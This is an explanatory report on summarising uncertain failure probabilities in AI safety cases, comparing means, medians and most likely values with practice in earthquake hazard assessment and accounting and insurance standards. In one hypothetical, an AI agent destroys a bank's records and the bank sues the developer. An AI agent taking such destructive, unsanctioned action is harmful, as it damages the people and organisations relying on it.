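The engineers of the invented AI service have evidence for a failure probability of 1 in 10 million if their argument is right. The figure of 1 in 100 for the bad case is closer to a guess. If they raise it to 1 in 10, the mean becomes

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01000009

This is ten times the old mean, but the most likely value and the median are still 1 in 10 million.

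This problem has arisen in earthquake engineering, where engineers estimate how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength, usually by combining several weighted models. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, describe two sets of studies of American nuclear sites from around 1990. In 1992, Cornell found that the two sets had broadly similar medians for a given site, but one had much higher means because it allowed for more uncertainty. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of American earthquake maps, include a warning that a few outlying models can dominate the average.

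The mean should still be sensitive to the bad case, though. If the failure rate in the bad case is ten times higher, the next task is about ten times as likely to fail, and an estimate that stays the same doesn't reflect this. If the evidence for that rate is weak, the engineers can report the mean for several bad cases and look for evidence about which is realistic.

The median can also be very sensitive to small changes in confidence. If the engineers' confidence in their argument fell from 51% to 49%, the median would jump from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, while the mean would rise by only 4%.

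The median can also depend on whether analysts attribute uncertainty to chance or to ignorance. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of earthquake methods, explains that analysts can treat earthquakes in a region as random or model individual faults whose positions they don't know. The second approach moves much of the uncertainty from chance to ignorance, which changes the median and other percentiles but leaves the mean about the same.

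The same could happen with the AI service. Suppose an engineer treats it as a random pick from many similar services, a tenth of which have a flawed safety argument, and includes the chance of a flaw in the failure probability itself. The uncertainty distribution then has a single spike at about 1 in 1,000. The median is ten thousand times higher than before, but the engineer's forecast for the next task is the same.

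Another problem with expected losses is that some loss distributions have no finite mean. Suppose the chance of a loss above x million dollars is 1/x, for any x of 1 or more. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $2.3 million to the expected loss. Losses between $10 million and $100 million add another $2.3 million, and so does every further tenfold range, so the total grows without limit even though the median loss is only $2 million.

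In practice, losses are limited. Capping the loss at $10 billion gives an expected loss of about $10 million, and capping it at $10 trillion gives about $17 million, so a rough cap is good enough here. The cap matters more when the tail is heavier. If the chance of exceeding x million dollars is 1/√x, the same change of cap raises the expected loss from about $200 million to $6.3 billion. Anyone reporting an expected loss for such a distribution should state the cap. Expected failure probabilities don't have this problem because a probability can't exceed 1.

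### Many tasks with one shared flaw

Suppose the invented service carries out 1,000 tasks. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.00100009, or about one. The chance of at least one failure depends on whether the argument is right:

- If it is right, the chance is 1 − 0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0001.
- If it is wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996.

Weighting these probabilities by the engineers' confidence gives 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.99996, or about 10%. If each task instead had an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

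| Over 1,000 tasks | Invented AI service | Independent risks of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 10% | 63% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 10 | 1.6 |

The shared flaw makes both a clean record and a long series of failures much more likely. If the company would notice the first failure and stop, the service is the safer of the two. The independent risks are preferable if failures would stay hidden for months, or if the company could survive one failure but not ten.

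Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, gives the example of a program that makes 100 attempts, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the scores cluster around zero. If all the attempts share the same chance, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, the average score is still zero, but the scores cluster around −50 and +50. Myers concludes that the mean is enough for a single attempt, but that the whole distribution matters for repeated attempts if the harm isn't proportional to the number of failures. One example is a driver crossing a desert, for whom using slightly too much fuel can be a disaster.

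Howard's general rule is that the probability of r failures in n tasks depends on the first n moments of the uncertainty distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The mean is only the first of these. For the AI service, the chance that the next two tasks both fail is the average of p², which is almost exactly 0.1 × 0.01², or 1 in 100,000. If each task had an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of failure, the chance would be 1 in a million.

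The probability that the second task fails if the first one has is the chance of two failures divided by the chance of one. This is 0.00001/0.001, or 1 in 100, so a single failure makes the next one ten times as likely. Howard makes the same point about a group of nuclear power plants with a low probability of failure. If one plant does fail, the probability that a second will fail can rise significantly.

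In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva use a thought experiment to question the special status of the mean. They imagine two boys with five biased coins between them. If we choose a boy and one of his coins at random before every toss, 54% of the tosses will come up heads in the long run. If we choose once and keep tossing the same coin, the long-run figure will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on the coin, but never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues think uncertainty about earthquakes resembles the second case, and they conclude that the mean has no better claim than the median or the mode to represent the distribution.

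That conclusion goes too far, because the mean is still the chance of heads on the next toss, 54%, even though it isn't the long-run frequency when the same unknown coin is tossed every time. The service's 10% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks is also an expected value, the weighted average of 0.01% and 99.996%. The mistake is to take the mean for one task and then treat the tasks as independent. A developer can avoid it by choosing the event that matters, such as any failure during the first year, and averaging the probability of that event.

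### What could a trial reveal?

A system that everyone knows fails once in 1,000 tasks has practically the same expected failure probability as the invented service. Suppose the developers run 500 trial tasks that resemble real ones, and failures in the trial do no harm. If the service's safety argument is wrong, the trial has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of exposing it. If there is no failure, the service's expected failure probability drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 135,000. The other system has a 39% chance of failing during the trial, but neither result would change the estimate of its failure probability, which is already known.

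Suppose each company plans 1,000 real tasks, each task earns $15,000, and each failure costs $10 million. Without a trial, both companies have an expected profit of about $5 million. For the service, that figure combines a 90% chance of earning about $15 million with a 10% chance of losing about $85 million. If the company runs the trial first and cancels the launch after any failure, its expected profit rises to about $13.4 million. The trial is worth about $8.4 million to this company and nothing to the other.

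Howard also proves that knowing in advance whether an event will happen is worth at least as much as learning its probability. For the system known to fail once in 1,000 tasks, learning the failure probability is worth nothing, but a list of the tasks that will fail would save about $10 million on average.

The National Academies review draws a similar distinction. If little new information is expected over a project's lifetime, the mean will probably stay the same, and the decision should depend on the current mean alone. Otherwise, it should also depend on how far the mean might move. In the review's example, a building's estimated earthquake risk later rises above the legal limit, and the owner has to pay for expensive strengthening work. The owner would gain little if the estimate fell instead. An AI developer could face the same imbalance if its customers come to rely on a service that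 it later has to withdraw.

A company can use expected values to compare launching now with testing first. But to do so it needs each possible failure probability and its weight, and a report that gives only the mean doesn't include them.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the loss is large enough, the expected loss can be high at any fixed probability above zero, however small. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. If the man doubts him, the mugger can promise more. In safety, the worry is that anyone could block any project by imagining a terrible enough disaster.

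Price (2023) addresses this objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* because it seems to apply to his own principle that the worse a potential disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that the objection is reasonable and says that any practical response must depend on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he thinks the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny".

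He uses the Challenger launch to show the harm that ignoring experts can do. When engineers recommended a delay, one NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April". NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed after the accident put the risk at about 1 in 100. On the engineers' figure, waiting was justified even if the possible loss was not astronomical.

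Price's answer works for the general debate about AI, but a safety case may claim a very low probability for a very large disaster. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. With 8 billion people alive, even a risk at that limit means 800 expected deaths. A critic could also count future generations and make the number as large as they like.

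For most safety cases, doubt about the argument means that the probability of failure isn't tiny. The invented service's expected failure probability comes from a 10% chance of an ordinary mistake, which reviewers can investigate. They can't investigate a mugger's promise, and someone could just as easily make up an enormous loss from delaying the project. A regulator can also limit the probability of a defined event, such as 1,000 or more deaths, as in the objective that Buhl and colleagues sketch, so that imagining a worse disaster doesn't change the calculation. The regulator still has to decide how much stricter the limit should be for worse events, and expected values alone may not be enough to decide this for the most extreme ones.

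### How strong is the knowledge behind the number?

Suppose two companies report an expected failure probability of 1 in 1,000. One has run 10 million tasks and counted about 10,000 failures. The other, the company with the invented service, has never seen a failure and relies on its engineers' judgement. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) describe a subjective probability as an exact number, such as 0.3. An assessor has to give such a number whether there is plenty of evidence or almost none.

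Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, therefore want a separate judgement of the "strength of knowledge", an idea they take from the risk researcher Terje Aven. Under the criteria they cite, knowledge is strong only if all of these conditions hold:

- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- Experts broadly agree.
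- There are enough reliable data.
- Analysts understand the phenomenon well and have models that give good predictions.

The expected failure probability of the invented service would fail at least the third.

Hafver and colleagues go further and replace probabilities with the labels "true", "false" and "uncertain". In their example, strong evidence shows that a machine-learning tool finds cracks in photographs as well as human experts looking at the same images. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. Until someone settles that doubt, the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection stays "uncertain". Hafver and colleagues warn against turning "uncertain" into a probability of 0.5, because that would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

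The labels are useful for finding weak points in an argument, but they are too coarse for a decision about risk, because "uncertain" covers both a 1% doubt and a 60% doubt. Hafver and colleagues would reject an argument with any remaining uncertainty, which could rule out almost every safety case for frontier AI.

A less drastic option is to report both the number and the strength of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already has separate scales for likelihood and confidence, as Zanetti (2023) notes in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Zanetti proposes that experts rank the values they find credible without attaching a probability to each. A decision-maker would require more confidence when more is at stake.

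One of his examples concerns moderate earthquakes in Italy. Of the 11 models in a national study, the two that experts rated highest predicted about 4.75 and 6.1 earthquakes a year. If the experts trust both equally, they believe the rate is near one of these values, not at their average of 5.4. The mean for the invented service has the same drawback.

The uncertainty distribution reflects some of the strength of knowledge. Another failure would hardly change the estimate for the company with 10,000 recorded failures, but if the invented service failed on its next task, its estimate would jump to 1 in 100. Reporting how much one new failure would change an estimate is therefore a simple way to show how firm it is. This doesn't cover possibilities the assessors never thought of, so they still need to give a judgement in words.

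These objections apply at least as strongly to the most likely value. A most likely value of "1 in 10 million" also doesn't show how good the evidence is, and it leaves out the doubt that the expected value includes.

### When the most likely value or the median is the better number

Some earthquake specialists prefer the median because outlying models have little effect on it, so designers don't have to revise their plans every time someone changes a guess about an unlikely case. The most likely value has the same advantage when one case is clearly much more likely than the others.

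The most likely value is also easier to audit. A reviewer can trace the service's 1 in 10 million back to test results and design documents. The mean depends on the guess of 1 in 100, which the reviewer may have no way to check. A developer who wants a better result could change that guess to 1 in 1,000 and lower the mean tenfold.

The most likely value also describes a single case that the engineers believe in, which helps them plan for normal operation. At a million tasks a year, the average is 1,000 failures, but the company would see almost none if the argument is right and about 10,000 if it is wrong. Hiring enough staff to handle 1,000 would be a mistake either way. The company should staff for the likely case and have a plan for shutting the service down if the argument is wrong.

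Engineers should also use the most likely value when they check whether the safety argument is right. If it is, the chance of a failure in the first 100 tasks is 1 in 100,000. Such a failure would make them more than 99.9% sure that the argument is wrong. A team that expected one failure per 1,000 tasks would give the same failure a chance of about 10% and might dismiss it as bad luck. Marzocchi and colleagues report a related problem with earthquake models, where testing against the mean alone can lead people to reject reliable models.

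The median is a sensible choice when overestimates do about as much harm as underestimates per unit of error, as they might in a schedule for routine maintenance.

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* concludes that the mean is always preferable for decisions about risk if only one number can be used. Engineers mostly follow this advice. Zanetti quotes a recent textbook that calls the mean "the nearly universal choice" for summarising such assessments.

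Cornell suggested a compromise for studies whose uncertainty was hard to quantify: multiply the median by the ratio of mean to median from better studies. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared the uncertainty in 30 studies, mostly of nuclear sites, to provide a benchmark for new ones. They warn against anchoring on past results. AI developers don't yet have a comparable collection of studies from which to take a ratio.

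The argument for using the most likely value fails for decisions about whether to launch a service, whether it meets a risk limit, or how much money to set aside for failures. For example, an insurer that based its premiums on the invented service's most likely failure probability would collect $1 for every $10,000 it could expect to pay out.

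## When do accounting standards use the most likely outcome?

Accounting standards use the most likely outcome mainly for one-off obligations, such as a single lawsuit, and only when the company will probably have to pay. The accounting choice is between the most likely loss and the expected loss, which are both amounts of money. An AI developer who cited these standards as a precedent for reporting the most likely value in a safety case would be applying them to a failure probability instead.

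Accountants also make two separate decisions. They first decide whether to record a liability (recognition), and then at what amount (measurement). If they don't record it, they don't have to choose between the two losses.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets accounting rules for companies in much of the world, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets them for the United States.

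### When does a company record a provision?

A provision is a liability of uncertain timing or amount. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, usually called IAS 37, a company records one if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a present obligation because of something that has already happened.
2. It will probably have to pay money or give up other resources.
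3. It can make a reliable estimate of the amount.

The first condition, that the obligation must exist whatever the company does next, rules out most of what a safety case covers. A company that can still switch off its AI service has no obligation for failures that haven't happened, so it records nothing for them, however likely they are.

A public promise doesn't change this. In March 2024, the committee that interprets the IASB's standards considered a manufacturer that had pledged to offset its emissions from a certain year onwards, and concluded that it would have no liability until it had emitted the gases. By the same reasoning, an AI company that promises to compensate anyone its model harms may have a liability even if no law requires it to pay, but only once the harm has occurred.

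For the second condition, "probable" means more likely than not. The same test applies when it is unclear whether an obligation exists. The IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* describe a company sued after ten people died following a wedding, possibly from food it sold. In the first year, its lawyers think it will probably not be found liable, so it records no provision. A year later, they think it probably will be, so it records one.

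Because of this threshold, a small change in the chance of losing a lawsuit can make the recorded loss jump. Suppose a company would owe $10 million in damages if it lost. At a 49% chance of losing, it records nothing, although its expected loss is $4.9 million. At 51%, it may record the full $10 million, although its expected loss has risen only to $5.1 million. A median failure probability can jump in the same way.

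The third condition seldom matters, because the IASB expects companies to be able to make an estimate in all but "extremely rare" cases.

The threshold for gains is much higher than for losses, which makes it harder for a company to look richer than it is. A company records a possible gain only when the gain is virtually certain. If the claimant in a lawsuit has a 60% chance of winning, the defendant records a provision but the claimant records nothing.

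### Expected value for a large population

When a provision covers a large population of items, IAS 37 requires the expected value. The example in the standard is a company that sells goods with a six-month warranty. Minor defects in all the goods would cost 1 million to repair, and major defects in all of them would cost 4 million. The company expects 75% of the goods to have no defects, 20% to have minor ones and 5% to have major ones:

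0.75 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 million + 0.05 × 4 million = 400,000

The most likely outcome for any one item under warranty is no defect, so adding up the most likely outcomes would give a provision of zero. But the company will almost certainly have to pay something. IAS 37 therefore applies the "more likely than not" test to the warranties as a whole.

In such a case the expected value is also a good prediction. Suppose the company sold 10,000 items and the defects are independent. A minor repair then costs 100 and a major one 400. The expected cost per item is 40, although no single item costs that amount. For all 10,000 items, the standard deviation is about 9,000, so the total has about a 95% chance of falling between 382,000 and 418,000. The most likely total and the median total are also close to 400,000.

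The agreement disappears when the items share a flaw. Suppose the company with the invented AI service promises to repair any damage from a failed task, at a cost of $1,000 per failure. It completes a million tasks, and nobody has yet checked the results. The expected cost is about $1 million, because there is a 10% chance that the safety argument is wrong and that about 10,000 tasks have failed. But the chance of any failure is only 19%, so IAS 37, read literally, doesn't let the company record a provision, even though it has a million similar obligations. The engineers' confidence in their argument would have to fall to about 55% before a payment became more likely than not, and the expected cost would by then be about $4.5 million.

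### The most likely outcome for a single obligation

For a single obligation, the IASB says that the most likely outcome "may be the best estimate", but the company must still consider the other possible outcomes. If these are mostly higher or mostly lower than the most likely one, the provision should be higher or lower too.

In the standard's example, a company has to repair a serious fault in a plant it built for a customer. The most likely outcome is that the first attempt succeeds, at a cost of 1,000. If there is a significant chance that the company will need more attempts, it has to record more than 1,000. The IASB doesn't specify how much more. Suppose each attempt costs 1,000, and the chances of needing one, two or three attempts are 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected cost is then

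0.6 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 1,500

A provision of either 1,200 or 1,500 would seem to satisfy the wording. The higher figure better fits the standard's general definition of the best estimate, which is the amount the company would rationally pay to settle the obligation or transfer it to someone else. A contractor who took over many such repairs for 1,200 each would lose 300 on average, so no sensible contractor would accept that price. The most likely cost is a good estimate of this amount only when the other outcomes are improbable or roughly balance out.

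The adjustment would also affect the $10 million lawsuit. A company with a 51% chance of losing could defend recording less than $10 million, because the only other outcome is paying nothing.

IAS 37 doesn't allow a company to record an upper bound as its best estimate. The company may increase the estimate to account for risk, but it must not deliberately overstate the liability. If it has already estimated the cost of a bad outcome cautiously, it can't also treat that outcome as more probable than it is.

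The possible outcomes can differ in timing as well as amount. In another of the IASB's illustrative examples, a nuclear company has a provision of 300 million for decommissioning, assuming the work will take place in 60 to 70 years. If the work took place 40 years later, the provision would be 136 million, because the company discounts future payments at 2% a year. The company records 300 million and gives the lower figure in its notes, so a reader who disagrees with the assumption has both numbers. If the company gave the delay a 25% chance, the expected value would be 259 million.

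### Why revenue rules offer a choice

IFRS 15, the standard for revenue from customers, covers cases where the amount a customer will pay is uncertain, for example because of a performance bonus. The company must estimate the payment using either the expected value or the most likely amount, whichever it expects to predict the payment better. The expected value may suit a company with many similar contracts, while the most likely amount may suit a contract with only two possible outcomes. Compensation for harm caused by a company's products falls under a different standard, IAS 37.

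The IASB's *IFRS 15 BC*, which explains the reasons for the standard, describes how this choice came about. In 2010 the IASB and the FASB, which developed the standard together, proposed to allow only the expected value. Many people who commented on the draft objected that this would be complex and costly, and that a company might end up reporting an amount it could never receive. The boards still thought that the expected value best reflected all the uncertainty, but readers of accounts were most interested in how much the company would eventually get, so the boards allowed the most likely amount as well.

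Suppose a company has an 80% chance of earning a $100,000 bonus. The most likely amount is $100,000 and the expected value is $80,000. Which is the better prediction depends on how errors are weighted. The most likely amount has the smaller average error ($20,000 against $32,000), but the expected value has the smaller average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. The boards didn't specify a weighting. Their objection to amounts that can't occur suggests that they cared more about being exactly right in most cases than about avoiding large errors.

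The boards also noted that, in practice, a company using the most likely amount doesn't need to quantify the less probable outcomes. This saves work when estimating a bonus, but if a safety case used the same method, nobody would have to estimate how bad a rare but severe AI failure could be.

Under IFRS 15, a company may include an uncertain amount in revenue only to the extent that a significant reversal is highly unlikely. The company with the 80% chance of a bonus may therefore have to leave the bonus out entirely, even though receiving it is the most likely outcome. The boards admitted that this rule biases estimates downwards, and accepted the bias because readers of accounts preferred revenue that wouldn't later be reversed.

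### Three methods for the same tax dispute

Companies also have to account for tax deductions that the authorities might reject. Under the IASB's *IFRIC 23 Uncertainty over Income Tax Treatments*, a company first decides whether the tax authority will probably accept its treatment. If so, it records the tax as filed and makes no allowance for the chance of losing. If not, it uses the most likely amount or the expected value, whichever it expects to predict the result better. The most likely amount may be better when there are only two possible outcomes or when the outcomes cluster around one value.

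The company has to assume that the authority will examine everything it has a right to examine and will know all the relevant facts. It can't reduce the liability to reflect the chance that an inspector won't notice.

In the IASB's worked example, the tax authority may add 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 or 1,000 to a company's taxable profit, with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 20% respectively. The most likely addition is 800, which is more pessimistic than the expected value of 10 + 80 + 120 + 240 + 200 = 650. The company chooses 650 because the possible outcomes are spread out.

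The American rule, part of ASC 740, uses a third method. According to *FIN 48* (2007), a summary of the rule's original version by the law firm Arnold & Porter, a company can count a tax benefit only if its position is more likely than not to be upheld. It then records the largest benefit that is more likely than not to be realised. Deloitte's *Uncertainty in Income Taxes* notes that here too the company has to assume that the tax authority will examine its position with all the relevant information.

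If the disputed deductions in the IASB's example total 1,000 and pass the first step, the company has a 50% chance of keeping at least 400 of them and an 80% chance of keeping at least 200. Only the second chance is more than 50%, so the company counts 200 and adds 800 to its taxable profit. The method picks a median, which can jump when the probabilities change slightly. If one percentage point of probability moved from an addition of 800 to an addition of 600, the company's addition would drop from 800 to 600, while the expected value would fall only from 650 to 648.

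The FASB introduced this rule because companies had treated uncertain tax positions differently, which made their accounts hard to compare. The IASB considered the same method but decided that a third option would complicate the choice. None of its other standards used the method, so adding it might also have made accounts less comparable. The IASB also gave comparability and lower costs as its reasons for the "probable" test.

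### The low end of the range in the United States

American companies follow ASC 450 for lawsuits and most other uncertain losses. They record a loss if they can reasonably estimate the amount and it is probable that the loss has already been incurred. "Probable" means "likely to occur", a stricter test than in IAS 37. When the two boards wanted the same level of confidence in their revenue standard, the IASB had to write "highly probable" where the FASB wrote "probable". Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that the American definitions contain no numbers, so companies must use judgement.

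The company records its best estimate of what it will finally pay. According to the accounting firm KPMG, this estimate isn't based on expected value techniques. If the company can give only a range and no amount is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest amount in the range.

PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for drug companies, gives the example of a dispute that will cost a company between $15 million and $35 million. If the company has no best estimate, it records $15 million, the low end of the range. Under IAS 37, if every amount in the range were equally likely, it would record the midpoint, $25 million, which is $10 million more for the same dispute.

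The FASB chose the minimum because the final loss is unlikely to be any lower. That makes $15 million a reasonable lower bound but a poor prediction. If every amount in the range is equally likely, the company will almost certainly pay more. It must therefore disclose any additional loss that is at least reasonably possible, and either estimate it or state that it can't. This rule appears in *AU Section 337B*, from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB.

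### A 1% chance of paying $1 billion

Suppose an AI agent has destroyed a bank's records, and the bank is suing the developer for $1 billion. The developer's lawyers estimate a 1% chance that the developer will have to pay the full amount and a 99% chance that it will pay nothing. The most likely outcome is no loss, and the expected loss is $10 million.

Under IAS 37, the developer records nothing because it probably won't have to pay. It would still be rational for the developer to pay about $10 million to get rid of the lawsuit, and perhaps more, since a $1 billion loss could bankrupt it. The IASB defines the best estimate as the amount a company would rationally pay to be rid of a liability, but a company applies this definition only to liabilities that have passed the first step. Under ASC 450, the developer also records nothing, because a loss with a 1% chance of occurring isn't likely.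 Deloitte contrasts this with fair value, which would include such a loss.

The rules on disclosure have a lower threshold. Under IAS 37, the developer must describe the lawsuit in its notes unless the possibility of paying is "remote". Where practicable, it must also estimate the financial effect. Under ASC 450, it must disclose a loss that is at least "reasonably possible", which means more than remote. Neither standard gives a number for "remote", but most accountants would probably call a 1% chance remote, so the accounts might not mention the lawsuit at all.

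The table shows what would change if the lawyers were less confident.

| Chance of paying $1 billion | Expected loss | IAS 37 | ASC 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | Nothing recorded, probably no disclosure | Nothing recorded, probably no disclosure |
| 20% | $200 million | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
| 45% | $450 million | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
| 55% | $550 million | Up to $1 billion recorded | Probably disclosure only |
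| 90% | $900 million | $1 billion recorded, or somewhat less | $1 billion recorded |

The disclosure rules have exceptions. In extremely rare cases, IAS 37 lets a company withhold details that would seriously harm its position in a dispute, though it still has to describe the dispute in general terms. Under ASC 450, when the bank hasn't noticed the damage or doesn't know who caused it, the developer has to disclose the possible claim only if the bank will probably make one and there is a reasonable possibility that it will succeed. The developer's accounts could therefore omit an AI failure that stays hidden for years.

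Suppose 200 developers each face an unrelated lawsuit of this kind. All of them record nothing, even though the chance that at least one will have to pay is about 87% and their expected payments total $2 billion. Each developer correctly reports its own most likely outcome, but anyone who added up their accounts to estimate the cost of AI failures would get zero.

The threshold does have the practical advantage that the lawyers only have to judge whether the chance of losing is above or below one half, and at 1% they can be confident of that. The expected loss would be $10 million if the chance is 1% and $50 million if it is 5%, and they may have little basis for choosing between the two. A safety case has to distinguish 1% from 5%, because the lower failure probability would be acceptable in some cases where the higher one might not be.

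### The IASB's attempts to change the rule

In June 2005, the IASB proposed using expected value for single obligations too. It argued that the most likely outcome isn't necessarily what a company would rationally pay to settle or transfer an obligation. It also wanted to drop the condition that payment must be probable, and instead reflect any doubt about payment in the amount recorded. Under this proposal, a company with an existing obligation and a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion would have recorded about $10 million, before any adjustments for risk and timing. The board published revised proposals on measurement in January 2010.

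Many companies and auditors objected. They argued that the expected value of a single obligation is often an amount the company will never pay, that probabilities for a one-off lawsuit are largely guesswork, and that estimating them would be expensive. The first objection is true, but it rules out expected value only if a provision is meant to predict the final payment. A company selling the obligation, or a buyer pricing it, needs to know what it is worth today. The second objection is stronger, because if a company has no basis for choosing between a probability of 1% and one of 5%, an exact provision may mislead readers more than a note describing the lawsuit would.

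The IASB never adopted the proposals. It suspended the work in 2010 because of this opposition and because it had other standards to finish. In March 2011, its interpretations committee was still referring a question about discount rates to the planned replacement for IAS 37, which was never issued. American investors complained that companies disclosed too little about possible losses, and too late. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* describes the FASB's July 2010 proposal to require more disclosure, which was also never adopted.

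The IASB returned to IAS 37 in January 2020 with a narrower project. EFRAG's *Provisions*, a page from the body that advises the European Commission on accounting standards, lists its three aims:

- to align the definition of a liability with the IASB's general framework
- to clarify which costs belong in a provision
- to specify whether the discount rate should reflect the risk that the company itself fails to pay

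The board published draft amendments on these points in November 2024. None of them would extend the expected value to single obligations or remove the "more likely than not" test, but they could considerably change the size of some provisions. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars reports in *Targeted improvement to IAS 37* that the board has tentatively decided to keep its proposal for a risk-free discount rate. A payment of $1 billion due in 20 years gives a provision of $673 million at a rate of 2% and $377 million at 5%.

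The amendments are not yet final. The IASB was still discussing them on 18 November 2026, when all 13 members agreed to keep the proposed rules on how companies would switch to the new requirements (IASB, 2026).

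## When do accounting and insurance rules require an expected value?

Accounting and insurance rules require an expected value for loans and insurance policies, even if a company has only one and will most likely lose nothing on it. A bank that has lent $1 billion and has a 1% chance of losing all of it in the next year has to record an expected loss of $10 million. But a company that is being sued for $1 billion records no provision if it has a 1% chance of having to pay.

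### One loan with a 1% chance of default

The bank's rule comes from IFRS 9, the IASB's standard for loans and other financial instruments. The bank records an "expected credit loss", and the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9* lists what this has to reflect:

- an unbiased, probability-weighted amount, which the bank finds by evaluating a range of possible outcomes
- the time value of money
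- reasonable information about the past, the present and the likely future, as far as the bank can get it without undue cost or effort

Under paragraph 5.5.18, the bank doesn't have to identify every scenario, but it must allow for both a loss and no loss, even if the chance of a loss is very low. The guidance to the standard, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, repeats this for cases where "the most likely outcome is no credit loss". It also rules out reporting the worst or best case.

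Suppose a bank lends $10 million to one company for five years. If the company defaults, the bank will recover $4 million by selling collateral and lose the other $6 million. The chance of default is 1% in the first year and 6% over the five years. For a new loan, IFRS 9 counts only defaults that might happen in the next 12 months. Ignoring interest, the expected credit loss is

0.01 × $6 million + 0.99 × $0 = $60,000

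PwC explains that this includes the entire loss from such a default, however long the loss takes to appear. The bank will never lose exactly $60,000 on this loan, and one objection to using expected values for lawsuits was that the actual loss would likewise not equal the expected value.

If the risk of default has increased significantly since the bank made the loan, the bank has to count possible defaults over the loan's remaining life. Suppose the chance of default rises to 4% for the next year and 15% for the remaining life. The allowance is $240,000 if the bank considers the increase insignificant and $900,000 if it considers the increase significant. IFRS 9 still has a threshold, and banks have some discretion in deciding when a loan crosses it. In one of the IASB's examples, a bank expects market conditions to keep getting worse but decides that the risk on its loan hasn't increased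 significantly. It still has to update its 12-month estimate to reflect the higher risk.

A loss can count toward the expected loss even if it depends on the creditor's own choice. In 2022, the IFRS Interpretations Committee concluded that a landlord who expects to forgive some of a tenant's unpaid rent should include that amount in the expected loss. Under IAS 37, by contrast, a company records nothing for a payment it can still avoid by its own future actions.

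Under the guidance, the average loss on a large group of similar loans can serve as a reasonable estimate. But past averages can be poor estimates if all the loans depend on the same economy. Suppose a bank expects to lose $10 million on a group of loans in the most likely economic scenario, which has a probability of 70%. It expects to lose $8 million in a boom and $60 million in a recession, each with a probability of 15%. The expected loss is $7 million + $1.2 million + $9 million = $17.2 million, so a bank that considered only the most likely scenario would record $7.2 million too little, even with thousands of loans.

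### Why banks no longer wait for a loss

Under the previous standard, IAS 39, a bank recorded a credit loss only after something had happened to cause it, such as a missed payment. The bank did not record losses from future events, however likely they were. Banks charge risky borrowers more interest to cover defaults, so they could report the extra interest as profit for years before recording any of the losses.

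During the financial crisis that started in 2007, critics complained that banks had recorded too few of their losses and had recorded them too late. The IASB had long accepted that its rules for financial instruments needed improving, and it says the crisis made the work more urgent. It finished the new rules, IFRS 9, in 2014, and companies had to apply them from 2018.

In 2016, the FASB replaced the American rule with ASC 326, which requires banks to record the expected loss over a loan's whole life from the first day, without IFRS 9's initial 12-month limit. The table compares the three rules for the $10 million loan.

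| Situation | IAS 39 | IFRS 9 | ASC 326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loan | $0 | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| Risk has risen significantly, but the borrower still pays on time | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Borrower has defaulted | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

The IASB and its American counterpart, the FASB, disagreed about how to record expected losses on new loans. The interest on a fairly priced loan already compensates the bank for the defaults it expects, so recording all the expected losses on the first day, as the American rule requires, makes the loan look worse than it is. As a compromise, the IASB counts only expected losses from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months, which makes its rule more complicated than the American one.

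ASC 326 also gives banks more freedom in how they calculate the loss. They can use a historical loss rate, adjusted for current conditions and forecasts, without weighting several scenarios. But they must include the risk of loss even if it is remote, unless they have grounds to expect no loss, as with US government bonds. The FASB requires a bank to count a remote loss on a loan but lets a company leave a remote loss from a lawsuit out of its accounts.

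Expected losses can be volatile because they depend on forecasts. Banks recorded large allowances early in the 2020 pandemic and released much of them in 2021, after many of the defaults they feared didn't happen. The original estimates could still have been right, since a good outcome had always been possible.

### A mean with a separate margin for risk

The IASB's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2017) requires insurers to estimate the probability-weighted mean of the full range of possible outcomes. They then add a separate "risk adjustment", which is the compensation they require for bearing uncertainty about the size and timing of claims. They also discount future payments and record any profit they haven't yet earned.

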